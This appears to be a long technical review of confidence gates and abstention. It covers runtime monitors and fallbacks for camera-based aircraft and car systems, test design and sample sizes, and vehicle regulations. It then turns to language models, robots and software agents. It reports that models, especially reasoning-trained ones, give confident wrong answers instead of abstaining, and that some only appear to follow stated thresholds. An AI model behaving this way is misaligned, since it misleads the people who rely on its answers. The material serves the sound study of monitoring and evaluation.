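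If the total allowed chance of a bound failing is 5%, a designer might allow 3% for a difficult corner and 1% for each of two straights. The larger allowance gives the corner a tighter bound, and the bounds on the straights grow only a little because errors there are small. A search program chooses both the regions and the allowances. All the bounds hold with at least 95% probability, and when they do, the machine stays within the calculated positions for the whole run.

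The method's test case was a simulated racing car, one-tenth of full size, that takes a corner using a laser scanner. The best version verified that the car stays at least 21.1 cm from the walls, compared with 20.0 cm for an earlier method whose error bounds vary with time. The calculation for 50 steps, or five seconds of driving, took between 152 and 233 hours, similar to the earlier method.

The analysis spends much of this time following separate cases. The car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so whenever its estimate could be positive or negative, the analysis has to follow both. Geng and colleagues merge similar cases to keep the number manageable. Lowering the limit from 50 cases per step to 25 cut the calculation from 74 hours to 49, but it also cut the verified distance from 19.9 cm to 9 cm.

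On the hill-climbing car, the new method reduced the total size of the calculated sets from 5.51 to 4.36, but it took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method. This test used blurred camera images, which were not in the network's training data. Geng and colleagues present this as a test under distribution shift, but they calibrated the network's error bounds on runs with the same blur as the test runs, so the shift was only relative to the training data.

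Neither system had a gate. To include one, engineers would need error bounds for the images the gate accepts, measured with the gate in operation. They would also have to continue the analysis after the gate triggers, until the fallback brings the system into a recovery set.

### What the analyses take on trust

Each method moves the uncertainty to a different place:

| Method | What the data must provide | What the model of the machine must provide |
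|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | Images that represent those in use, in a fixed mix | The effect of each command |
| Assumption monitor | Nothing for safety, but error rates to predict aborts | The effect of each command and the starting position |
| CoCo | Past runs that represent current ones, to calibrate the monitors | Enough detail to reproduce most safe runs |
| Reachability with regional bounds | Independent runs under the same conditions as in use | Exact equations of motion |

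The racing car's equations, for example, assume that its tyres never slip, so the verified 21 cm includes no allowance for skidding. On a wet floor, the car could skid while the laser scanner was also giving worse readings, so the model of its motion and the error bounds could fail at the same time.

A wrong model of the motion is easier to detect than unrepresentative data. One of CoCo's monitors compares recent observations with the model's equations, as ModelPlex's monitor does. Detecting unrepresentative data requires measuring the network's errors in new conditions, which takes a second source for the machine's true position.

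## Test cases for abstention and how much they can show

Testing a confidence gate also requires a way to determine, independently of the gate's own score, whether it should have abstained. Without this, testers can't mark a run as passed or failed.

### Deciding when the gate should have abstained

Testers can label a case by its input, meaning that the gate should abstain whenever an image differs from the training images, for instance because of fog. They can also label it by the network's error, meaning that the gate should abstain whenever that error exceeds the tolerated bound. Labelling by input is easier because testers know which images they added fog to without measuring anything. But the detection claim is about errors, and the two methods often give different labels.

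Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured the disagreement using two kinds of image classifier and 27 sets of unusual images, which contained new kinds of object, altered photographs or deliberate attacks. They simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unusual image and accepts every ordinary one. When the unusual images showed new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. The detector did worse with altered images and attacks.

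It is also unclear how different an input must be to count as "unusual". One of the networks classified 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness, and 37.9% after the largest increase. If testers decide that the gate should reject all the moderately brightened photographs, that decision is wrong for roughly four in five of them, which the network classified correctly.

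Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The first monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the declared landing conditions. The second looks for unusual values of four image properties, such as brightness. The third looks for unusual values inside the network. Their results give these shares:

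| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of the network's errors rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Declared landing conditions | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 48% |

The first two monitors hardly do better than rejecting images at random, which would give the same percentage in both columns. The network was right on 78% of the images outside the declared conditions and 80% of those inside. Together, the monitors catch 48% of the errors mainly because they reject 41% of all images, although Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other.

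The labels differ even more on damaged images. After the researchers added light noise, the image-property monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was still right on 68% of them. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the same monitor caught only 16% of these errors.

Testers have some good reasons to label by input. If an object belongs to none of the network's classes, every answer is wrong, so labeling by input and labeling by error give the same result. In the field, testers often know that it is raining but not how far off the estimate is. The possibility that a network was right in fog by luck is a weaker reason, because testers can measure its error rate on many foggy images. A network that is right on 99% of them is not relying on luck.

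Labelling test cases by error requires choosing which errors to count. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors for a network that plans a car's path. They first defined a failure as a planned path that was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's or that caused a new collision. Novelty scores predicted these failures at close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53. A monitor trained on labelled failures reached 0.90 using only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. When a failure was instead defined as passing within 1 m of another road user, the same kind of monitor reached only 0.70.

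A monitor can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising situations where errors are common, rather than the errors themselves. Advani and colleagues' best monitor reached 0.925 for heading errors above 10 degrees. But these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone reached 0.795. Within sharp turns, every monitor was close to chance.

Testers can also look at what happens to the vehicle. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) simulated a car that has to brake for a pedestrian. They ran 53 simulations with smoke, sun flare and other disturbances, with and without a monitor that stops the car. The monitor prevented only half of the accidents, although it caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and gave false alarms on just 6.5% of images. It also cut the time the car spent driving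 by 80 percentage points, because a single false alarm ended the run. Accidents happened in 15% of the simulations, or about eight, so half is about four accidents and a very rough estimate.

Testers of a confidence gate need both the error label, to check whether the gate triggered when it should have, and the outcome, to check whether triggering helped.

### Nine kinds of test

The tests below are for the taxiing aircraft, with a tolerated error of 1.3 m. The time limits are examples.

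| Test | Input | Expected behaviour | Pass criterion | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual worsening | Rain that gets heavier over a minute | The gate triggers by the first excessive error | The network never has control after an error above 1.3 m | Detection |
| Sudden loss of a sensor | The camera image goes black or freezes | The gate triggers at once | The fallback has control within 0.3 s | Detection and switching |
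| New object, ordinary scene | A baggage trolley beside the centre line on a clear day | The network stays accurate or the gate triggers | No excessive error while the network has control | Detection |
| Confident errors | Images with shadows that gave large errors and high scores | The gate triggers | Missed triggers stay below a stated rate | Detection |
| Forced low scores | Test software replaces the score with a low, missing or invalid value | The fallback takes over | Every injected value leads to a handover within 0.2 s | Switching |
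| Worst recoverable moment | A forced trigger when the aircraft can only just stop in time | The aircraft stops on the taxiway | No wheel leaves the pavement | Arrival |
| Hard cases within competence | Dusk, tyre marks, a wet but readable taxiway | The network keeps control | False alarms stay below a stated rate | None of the three, but coverage depends on it |
| Many units at once | Forced triggers in 20 simulated aircraft at one airport | Each reaches a safe stopping place | No aircraft blocks a runway or an emergency route | Arrival, for the fleet |
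| Return to normal | The rain stops after the gate has triggered | The fallback keeps control until the return conditions hold | No early return, and a new trigger if the rain resumes | Switching and detection |

If the tests left out the hard cases, a gate that always abstains would pass nearly all the rest. Testers should set the limits for missed triggers and false alarms before the tests begin, so that nobody can meet one limit by relaxing the other.

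Tests of gradually worsening conditions need many small steps, because a monitor that works in mild and severe conditions can fail in between. Dario and colleagues' image-property monitor caught 19% of the network's errors under light frosted blur, 16% under medium blur and 70% under heavy blur. Testing only under heavy blur would have made the monitor look much better than it was.

The sensor test needs a frozen image as well as a black one. A black image looks unlike anything in the training data, but a frozen image may be a clear picture of where the aircraft was ten seconds ago. The confidence score would then stay high, and only a check that the image keeps changing would reveal the problem.

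The right response to a new object depends on what the network is designed to do. TaxiNet estimates a position and doesn't detect obstacles, so a trolley matters in this test only if it disturbs the estimate. If the trolley blocks the way, another system has to stop the aircraft.

Confident errors are hard to produce on demand, so testers collect them from earlier runs or search for them. They must not test on the images used to set the threshold, since the designer has already adjusted the gate to catch the errors in those images. Artificial damage, such as the deleted frames in the tests by Gaus and colleagues, is easier to produce but may not resemble real degradation, such as rain on a lens.

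Forcing a trigger removes detection from the test, so if the aircraft then runs off the taxiway, the cause must be the switch to the fallback or the fallback itself. Forcing a trigger across a whole fleet would also have tested for the problem that stranded driverless taxis during San Francisco's blackout, when many cars needed help at the same time.

### One test from the first rain to standstill

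Suppose an aircraft taxis along the centre line at 5 m/s in a simulator. To pass the test, the gate must trigger no later than the first error above 1.3 m and hand over within 0.2 seconds, and the aircraft must stop on the taxiway.

The camera takes ten images per second. For each image, the test computer logs the time, the network's estimate, the score, the threshold and which controller has control. It also logs the steering and brake commands, the brakes' response, the amount of rain, and the aircraft's true position, heading and speed. All these records must be timed by the same clock, since a delay of 0.1 seconds matters.

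The testers simulate the same rain twice, once with the gate switched off and once with it on:

| Time | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0 s | Rain begins | Rain begins |
| 23.4 s | | The score first drops below the threshold |
| 23.5 s | | The fallback takes over and commands the brakes |
| 23.9 s | | The brakes take effect |
| 25.1 s | The error first exceeds 1.3 m | |
| 27.2 s | | The aircraft stands still |
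| 31.0 s | The aircraft leaves the taxiway | |

The aircraft rolls 2 m before the brakes take effect. It then slows at 1.5 m/s² and rolls another 5²/(2 × 1.5) = 8.3 m, so it stops 10.3 m after the command. The handover takes 0.1 seconds and the aircraft stays on the taxiway, so it passes the test.

Lead time is the interval between the trigger and a later event, so it depends on which event the testers choose. For the detection claim, the event is the first excessive error, which came 1.6 seconds after the gate triggered. For the arrival claim, it is the last moment at which the fallback could still have saved the aircraft. With the gate off, the aircraft finally rolls straight towards the edge. It needs 10.3 m to stop and covers that distance in 2.1 seconds at full speed, so the last recoverable moment is 31.0 − 2.1 = 28.9 s, which gives a lead time of 5.4 seconds.

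A gate that triggered at 27 s would have failed the detection test by 1.9 seconds, but the aircraft would still have stopped on the taxiway. The testers can confirm the last recoverable moment by restarting the simulation at 28.5 s, 28.7 s and so on, and forcing a trigger each time.

The delay from the start of the rain to the trigger, 3.5 seconds here, is much less useful. In a drizzle that never pushes the error above 1.3 m, the same trigger would be a false alarm no matter how soon it came.

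Testers need the run with the gate off because braking changes what the camera sees, so the braking aircraft's log does not show when the error would have become excessive if the aircraft had kept going. On a real taxiway, testers cannot repeat the same rain, but they can let a pilot steer while the computer records when the gate would have triggered and when the network's error became excessive. These runs, like calibration runs with a pilot, may leave out the hardest images.

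### How many passes a claim needs

Suppose testers draw n independent cases and the gate passes every one. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p once this chance is 5% or less, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

This gives 299 passes for a failure rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. For the 1% limit, a plan that allows one failure needs 473 tests, and a plan that allows two needs 628.

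A team has to set the number of allowed failures before testing starts. Suppose it plans to stop after 299 passes but, after one failure, decides to continue to 473 tests and pass the gate if there are no more failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, the gate now has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Repeated repairs cause a similar problem. A gate with a failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. If its developers make ten repairs that don't change the failure rate and run 299 new tests after each one, the gate has a 40% chance of passing at least one series, and a regulator who sees only that series will be misled.

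A gate that meets the requirement can also fail. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it passes all 299 tests only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, its true failure rate must be no higher than about 0.035%.

Only runs in which the network's error exceeds the bound count towards these numbers, because a trigger can't be missed in the others. If the error exceeds the bound in 2% of runs, testers need about 15,000 randomly chosen runs to get 299 relevant ones.

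The test cases must be a random sample from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Suppose 3% of excessive errors come from low sun, and the gate misses all of these but catches all the others, so its true miss rate is 3%. If the testers choose 299 excessive errors caused by rain, the gate catches them all, and the testers wrongly conclude that its miss rate is below 1%. If they instead draw 299 excessive errors at random from normal operation, the chance of getting no low-sun case is only about 0.01%.

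Random sampling is difficult before an aircraft enters service, because nobody has a list of all future taxi runs to draw from. Testers use past weather records, airport schedules and simulated traffic instead. Guerin and colleagues assume that their test data represent real operating conditions, but they note that this assumption would need strong justification in practice.

### Tests that search for failures

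Random sampling wastes most runs on easy cases. A search program instead changes the scenario after each run to make a failure more likely. For example, if a car cutting in nearly caused a crash, the program makes the car cut in later in the next run.

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) compared three ways of finding new training cases for a monitor that predicts collisions while Baidu's Apollo driving software runs in a simulator. One method picked scenarios at random, one searched for crashes, and their own searched for cases in which the monitor was wrong. After six hours of simulation with each method, they retrained the monitor on the results and tested it on the dangerous moments it had originally missed. On a highway, it caught 13.5% of these moments after random selection, 12.9% after the search for crashes and 31.2% after the search for monitor errors.

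The search for crashes did no better than random selection here, perhaps because the monitor learns little from crashes it already predicts. For a confidence gate, this suggests searching for errors that are both large and given high confidence scores.

These searches don't give a failure rate. If a search finds 50 missed triggers in 1,000 runs, that doesn't mean the rate in normal operation is 5%, because the search was designed to find them. Finding none is encouraging, but it can't be turned into a bound on the failure rate unless we know how likely the search is to find failures that exist.

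Even random selection in a simulator doesn't give a real-world rate unless the scenarios occur in realistic proportions. Cheng and colleagues selected their test data at random, and a third of the highway runs and three quarters of the intersection runs ended in a collision, far more than in real traffic.

Testers can correct for an uneven selection of tests if they know how often each condition occurs in operation. Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of operation but half of 1,000 tests, and the gate fails 10 of the 500 heavy-rain tests and none of the others. The estimated overall failure rate is 0.01 × 2% = 0.02%. But 500 passes in other weather are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% there, so the extra rain tests provide much more evidence about the gate's performance in rain than about the aircraft's overall safety.

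### Detection rates, lead times and false alarms

The initial monitor of Cheng and colleagues, before any searching, shows how much the unit of counting matters. They set its threshold to allow false alarms on 5% or 1% of individual frames, with 20 frames per second. Their published rates give these counts for whole runs:

| Scenario | Permitted false alarms per frame | Crashes with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm |
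|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway | 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Intersection | 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Intersection | 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

At the 5% setting, the monitor caught every highway crash but also raised an alarm in 84% of safe highway runs. A gate that stopped the car at every alarm would rarely let it finish a safe highway run. Requiring three alarms in a row only reduced the number of safe highway runs with a false alarm from 42 to 39.

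The median lead time before a crash was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the intersection. Cheng and colleagues labelled only the last 3 seconds before a crash as dangerous, so more than half of the highway warnings began at moments labelled safe. Most safe runs also had an alarm, so some of these early warnings may have been coincidences.

Whether 2.8 seconds is enough depends on the fallback. The car that needed 45 m to stop from 15 m/s takes 5.5 seconds, but hard braking at 8 m/s² would cut this to about 2.4 seconds. A simpler monitor that estimates the time to collision also warned before every crash at the intersection, but typically only 1.1 seconds ahead.

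Results from real roads are less impressive. *BATON* (2026) uses recordings of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems. At one false alarm per hour, the best model predicted 28% of the takeovers. Its median warning time was 3.0 seconds, the longest the test could record. The label here is whether the driver took over, which differs from both labels above because a driver may take over when the system is working well, or fail to take over when it isn't.

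Some studies of robots that follow spoken or written instructions measure lead time more strictly. *RESCUE* (2026) compares the time of each alarm with the last moment the robot could still recover. When the robot carried on after an alarm, every monitor raised the alarm too late in more than half of the episodes that had both an alarm and a last recoverable moment. One monitor, set to give false alarms in 5% of validation episodes, gave them in 26.5% of test episodes. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), an updating monitor gave false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful episodes in most tests, but in 19% to 37% when several conditions changed together.

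Even a correct alarm may not improve the outcome. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests in which faults began at random times and sometimes only partly cleared. A monitor that looked only at the current state had a detection rate of 41% and triggered the fallback about 30 times on average. The car completed 44% of its missions, the same share as without a monitor.

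### What the rules test

A test of the stop begins once the system has decided to stop. A test of the decision checks whether the system recognises the situations in which it should. Current rules and standards treat the two very differently:

| Rule or standard | The decision to stop | The stop |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | The system must recognise its limits, including reduced sensor range | Limits on timing and braking that testers can measure on a track |
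| New UN regulation on automated driving | The manufacturer must argue in a safety case that the system is safe | The safety case covers this too, with supporting tests |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | The system must recognise when it is leaving its declared operating conditions | The vehicle must reach a condition of minimal risk |
| ISO 21448, on hazards without a fault | Developers must look for conditions that mislead the system, and test them | Part of the same analysis |
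| ASTM F3269, on run-time assurance for aircraft | Covers the monitor and the switch | Covers the recovery function |
| EASA's guidance on machine learning | Applicants must define the operating conditions of the learned component | Not its main subject |
| Proposed US brake rule | Not covered | Sets a maximum stopping distance |

Under UN Regulation 157, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. During the manoeuvre, the car should brake at no more than 4 m/s². Testers can check both numbers with a clock and an accelerometer. Checking that the car made the request at the right moment is harder, because testers have to decide when its sensors were no longer good enough.

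The newer UN regulation has a wider scope but fewer fixed tests. UN members adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said at a UN meeting in March that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail tests.

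This approach allows manufacturers to present the evidence a confidence gate needs, such as missed-trigger rates with their sample sizes, but doesn't guarantee that they will. A safety case could consist mostly of successful stops. A parallel UN technical regulation requires simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Forced triggers would suit track tests, but measuring missed triggers requires far more runs than a track can provide.

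Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation but lets manufacturers use another measure. By the same reasoning as for the 299 passes, showing that a vehicle meets this target through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. No manufacturer can do that before selling a vehicle, so the argument has to combine tests with proofs, simulation and data from service.

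ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring a test of the decision. It deals with accidents in which no part is broken, such as when a camera system misreads a shadow as the centre line. Developers must test the system under the misleading conditions they know about and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable, but the standard doesn't set a universal pass rate. ASTM F3269 covers every part of a Simplex design, but it suits a monitor that checks a clear physical limit, such as a limit on GPS position, better than one that uses a learned score.

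EASA's approach depends on translating declared conditions into something a monitor can check. Dario and colleagues found this difficult even with data made for landing research. Only 64% of the training images were inside the declared landing conditions, and the records did not cover weather or lighting, so their monitor could check only position and attitude.

In the United States, the July 2026 announcement launched a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for developing performance standards, but it contained no standards itself, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). A separate June proposal, described in Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), would measure a driverless car's stopping distance from when the driving system sends the electronic brake command, so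 a car that sends the command five seconds too late could still pass.

Officials also plan to test behaviour. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that the head of the US road-safety regulator wants objective standards, so that manufacturers can know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. Such certainty is realistic when testing how a vehicle stops on a marked course. Testing the decision to stop is harder, because a fixed, published set of situations would let manufacturers train their systems on the test. Regulators could instead draw secret cases at random, but the result would then be a statistical bound, and a good system might fail by chance.

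An opinion article in Streetsblog USA proposes that manufacturers identify risky road situations and demonstrate what the vehicle does in each when its confidence drops. This would test more than the brakes, but regulators would also need cases where confidence should drop but doesn't. The regulator's warning letter of 8 July 2026 contains some good candidates. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), it described driverless vehicles that failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Testers could reasonably use the input to label these as cases for abstention, because a car should not drive into an active emergency scene even if its lane estimate is accurate to the centimetre.

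## Abstention in language models and software agents

Designers can add a confidence gate to a language model, just as they can to a camera network. But users can type anything, so nobody can list the conditions of use the way an aircraft maker lists weather and lighting. The fallback for a language model is to decline to answer, ask the user a question, or stop partway through a task, whereas a vehicle would brake.

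### Confidence scores for text

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole reply. This is the most obvious confidence score, but it depends heavily on wording and also on length. If a model gives a probability of 0.3 each to "7 March", "March 7" and "the seventh of March", it puts 0.9 on one date, but no single reply scores above 0.3. A reply of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each scores only 0.36.

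Designers can avoid the wording problem by having the model answer several times and checking whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates. A gate that required agreement would have abstained. But the same model said there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts, when there is only one. At least five of those answers must have been identical, so agreement doesn't catch mistakes that a model makes consistently.

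Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a gate of this kind on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

The model can also assess its own answer. To compute a score called P(True), a program shows the model a question and the model's answer in a new conversation, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to "yes". Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is easier, but the open models tested in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) nearly always gave high percentages.

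Cautious wording is a poor substitute for a confidence score. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, but hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

A long reply may need a separate score for each claim, because a biography can have the right birthplace but the wrong date. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes giving the whole reply with the doubtful claims highlighted. This keeps the useful parts, but the reader has to notice the highlighting and decide whether to trust those claims.

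### Questions that have no definite answer

All these scores estimate whether an answer is right, but some questions have no right answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions and sorted them into six types. The examples here are illustrative:

| Type | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
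| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won last night's match? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Is it better to live in a city or a village? |
| Underspecified context | The situation lacks a necessary detail | A train leaves at nine. When does it arrive? |
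| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | How far is it to Springfield? |

The researchers counted a model as abstaining if it answered "I don't know", asked for details or pointed out the problem with the question. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Their main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. This ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

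Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help. The reasoning text often included expressions of doubt, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect that a problem is unsolvable, but the models still don't abstain.

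Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this happens because the training rewards definite correct answers. That is plausible, but they compared only two pairs of models, and changing the reasoning effort of another model, o1, gave mixed results. The model they used to judge the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention made models abstain more often, without much loss of precision.

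Missing details are a particular problem for a gate. In an example from the paper, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give without giving the dog's weight. If the model assumes 10 kg each time, it will answer 50 mg each time, and a gate based on agreement will accept that answer. The right dose for a 30 kg dog is 150 mg.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the 2025 scores don't describe current ones. But *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models that plan a robot's actions, found that more reasoning effort also reduced abstention across the GPT 5.4 family.

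### Why scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that developers select models using tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

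They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly lists the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) Answering only when p > t is Chow's rule from "Choosing the threshold by cost", applied to an exam.

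Suppose a model is certain of its answers to 60 of 100 questions, all of them correct, and has a 25% chance of being right on each of the other 40. Under ordinary scoring, guessing on those 40 gives an expected score of 70 points, while abstaining gives 60. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so guessing gains 10 points on average but loses 30. Its expected score falls to 40, while abstaining still gives 60. With t = 0.2, a wrong answer loses only a quarter of a point, and guessing is ahead again with an expected score of 62.5.

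A comparison in the 2026 paper shows that this happens in practice. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains much more and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

The arithmetic shows that guessing raises test scores, but not that tests are the main reason models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another possible reason, which is that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, models could keep guessing even after every public test changed its scoring.

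Another objection is that one penalty cannot suit every error, since a wrong acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues accept this and defend stated thresholds as a practical compromise. They also acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on missing context, which make up much of AbstentionBench.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining when uncertain. That is true, but it doesn't establish coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

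### A threshold in the prompt or in the code

The proposal also assumes that a model can apply a threshold when the prompt states one. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the 12 versions abstained on 20% of trivia questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 91%.

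The models only appeared to comply. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Moon then stated the probability that the model's answer was right, so that the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

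The four frontier models in the 2026 paper abstained more as the threshold rose, but according to Moon, at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that never answers would have. These results don't refute Kalai and colleagues, who want developers to select models on such tests, because the developers of these models had not done so.

Moon also moved the threshold out of the prompt and into ordinary code. The code adjusts P(True) using questions with known answers, then releases the model's answer only if the result exceeds t:

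| Threshold | Instruction in the prompt: share answered | Accuracy | Threshold in code: share answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Raising the threshold can never make the code answer more questions. At a threshold of 0.5, the code scored clearly better than the instruction, mostly because it answered many more questions. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both scored almost the same as never answering.

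The figures for the code also make it look somewhat better than it is, because Moon adjusted the scores with labels from the same set of questions. When the adjustment was based on one trivia dataset and the questions came from another with more obscure subjects, the code answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by never answering.

Training a model to follow thresholds worked less well. After Moon trained one on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 93%. A gate that behaved this way would fail the switching claim, because an irrelevant instruction disabled abstention.

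*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents another training method meant to make models follow thresholds without outside code. But even if a trained model follows every threshold in a test, engineers can't prove that it always will, as they can for code that compares two numbers.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot that is unsure which action its user wants can ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses conformal calibration to decide when a robot with a language-model planner should ask. In a simplified version, engineers record the probability that the planner assigns to the right action in each of 99 sample tasks and use the fifth-lowest probability, say 0.15, as the cutoff.

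For a new task, the robot keeps every action to which the planner gives a probability of at least 0.15. It acts if exactly one action remains and otherwise asks the user. Suppose a user says "bring me the cup", and the planner gives 0.55 to the red cup, 0.40 to the blue cup and 0.05 to a bowl. Two actions remain, so the robot asks which cup the user wants.

If new tasks are exchangeable with the samples, the right action is among those kept in at least 95% of tasks, by the same rank argument that bounds missed triggers. If the person also always answers correctly, the robot does the right thing in at least 95% of tasks. Like the bound on missed triggers, this guarantee holds only on average.

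The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks. If an overconfident planner gives the right action a probability of only 0.02 in a tenth of the sample tasks, the cutoff falls to 0.02, and the robot asks about the bowl as well. A poor score leads to more questions instead of more mistakes. Moon's experiment gives an idea of how many questions a person might get, since the code held back 54% of trivia questions at a threshold of 0.5, 83% at 0.75 and 96% at 0.9.

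Without calibration, robot planners tend to ask too rarely. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* tested six models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, abstained on only 16.5% of the pairs. Across all six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects, such as either of two cups.

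### Stopping halfway through a task

A software agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send emails, change files or make payments. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents in simulated environments. It used 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail. The agent should complete one task but decline the other or ask about it. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

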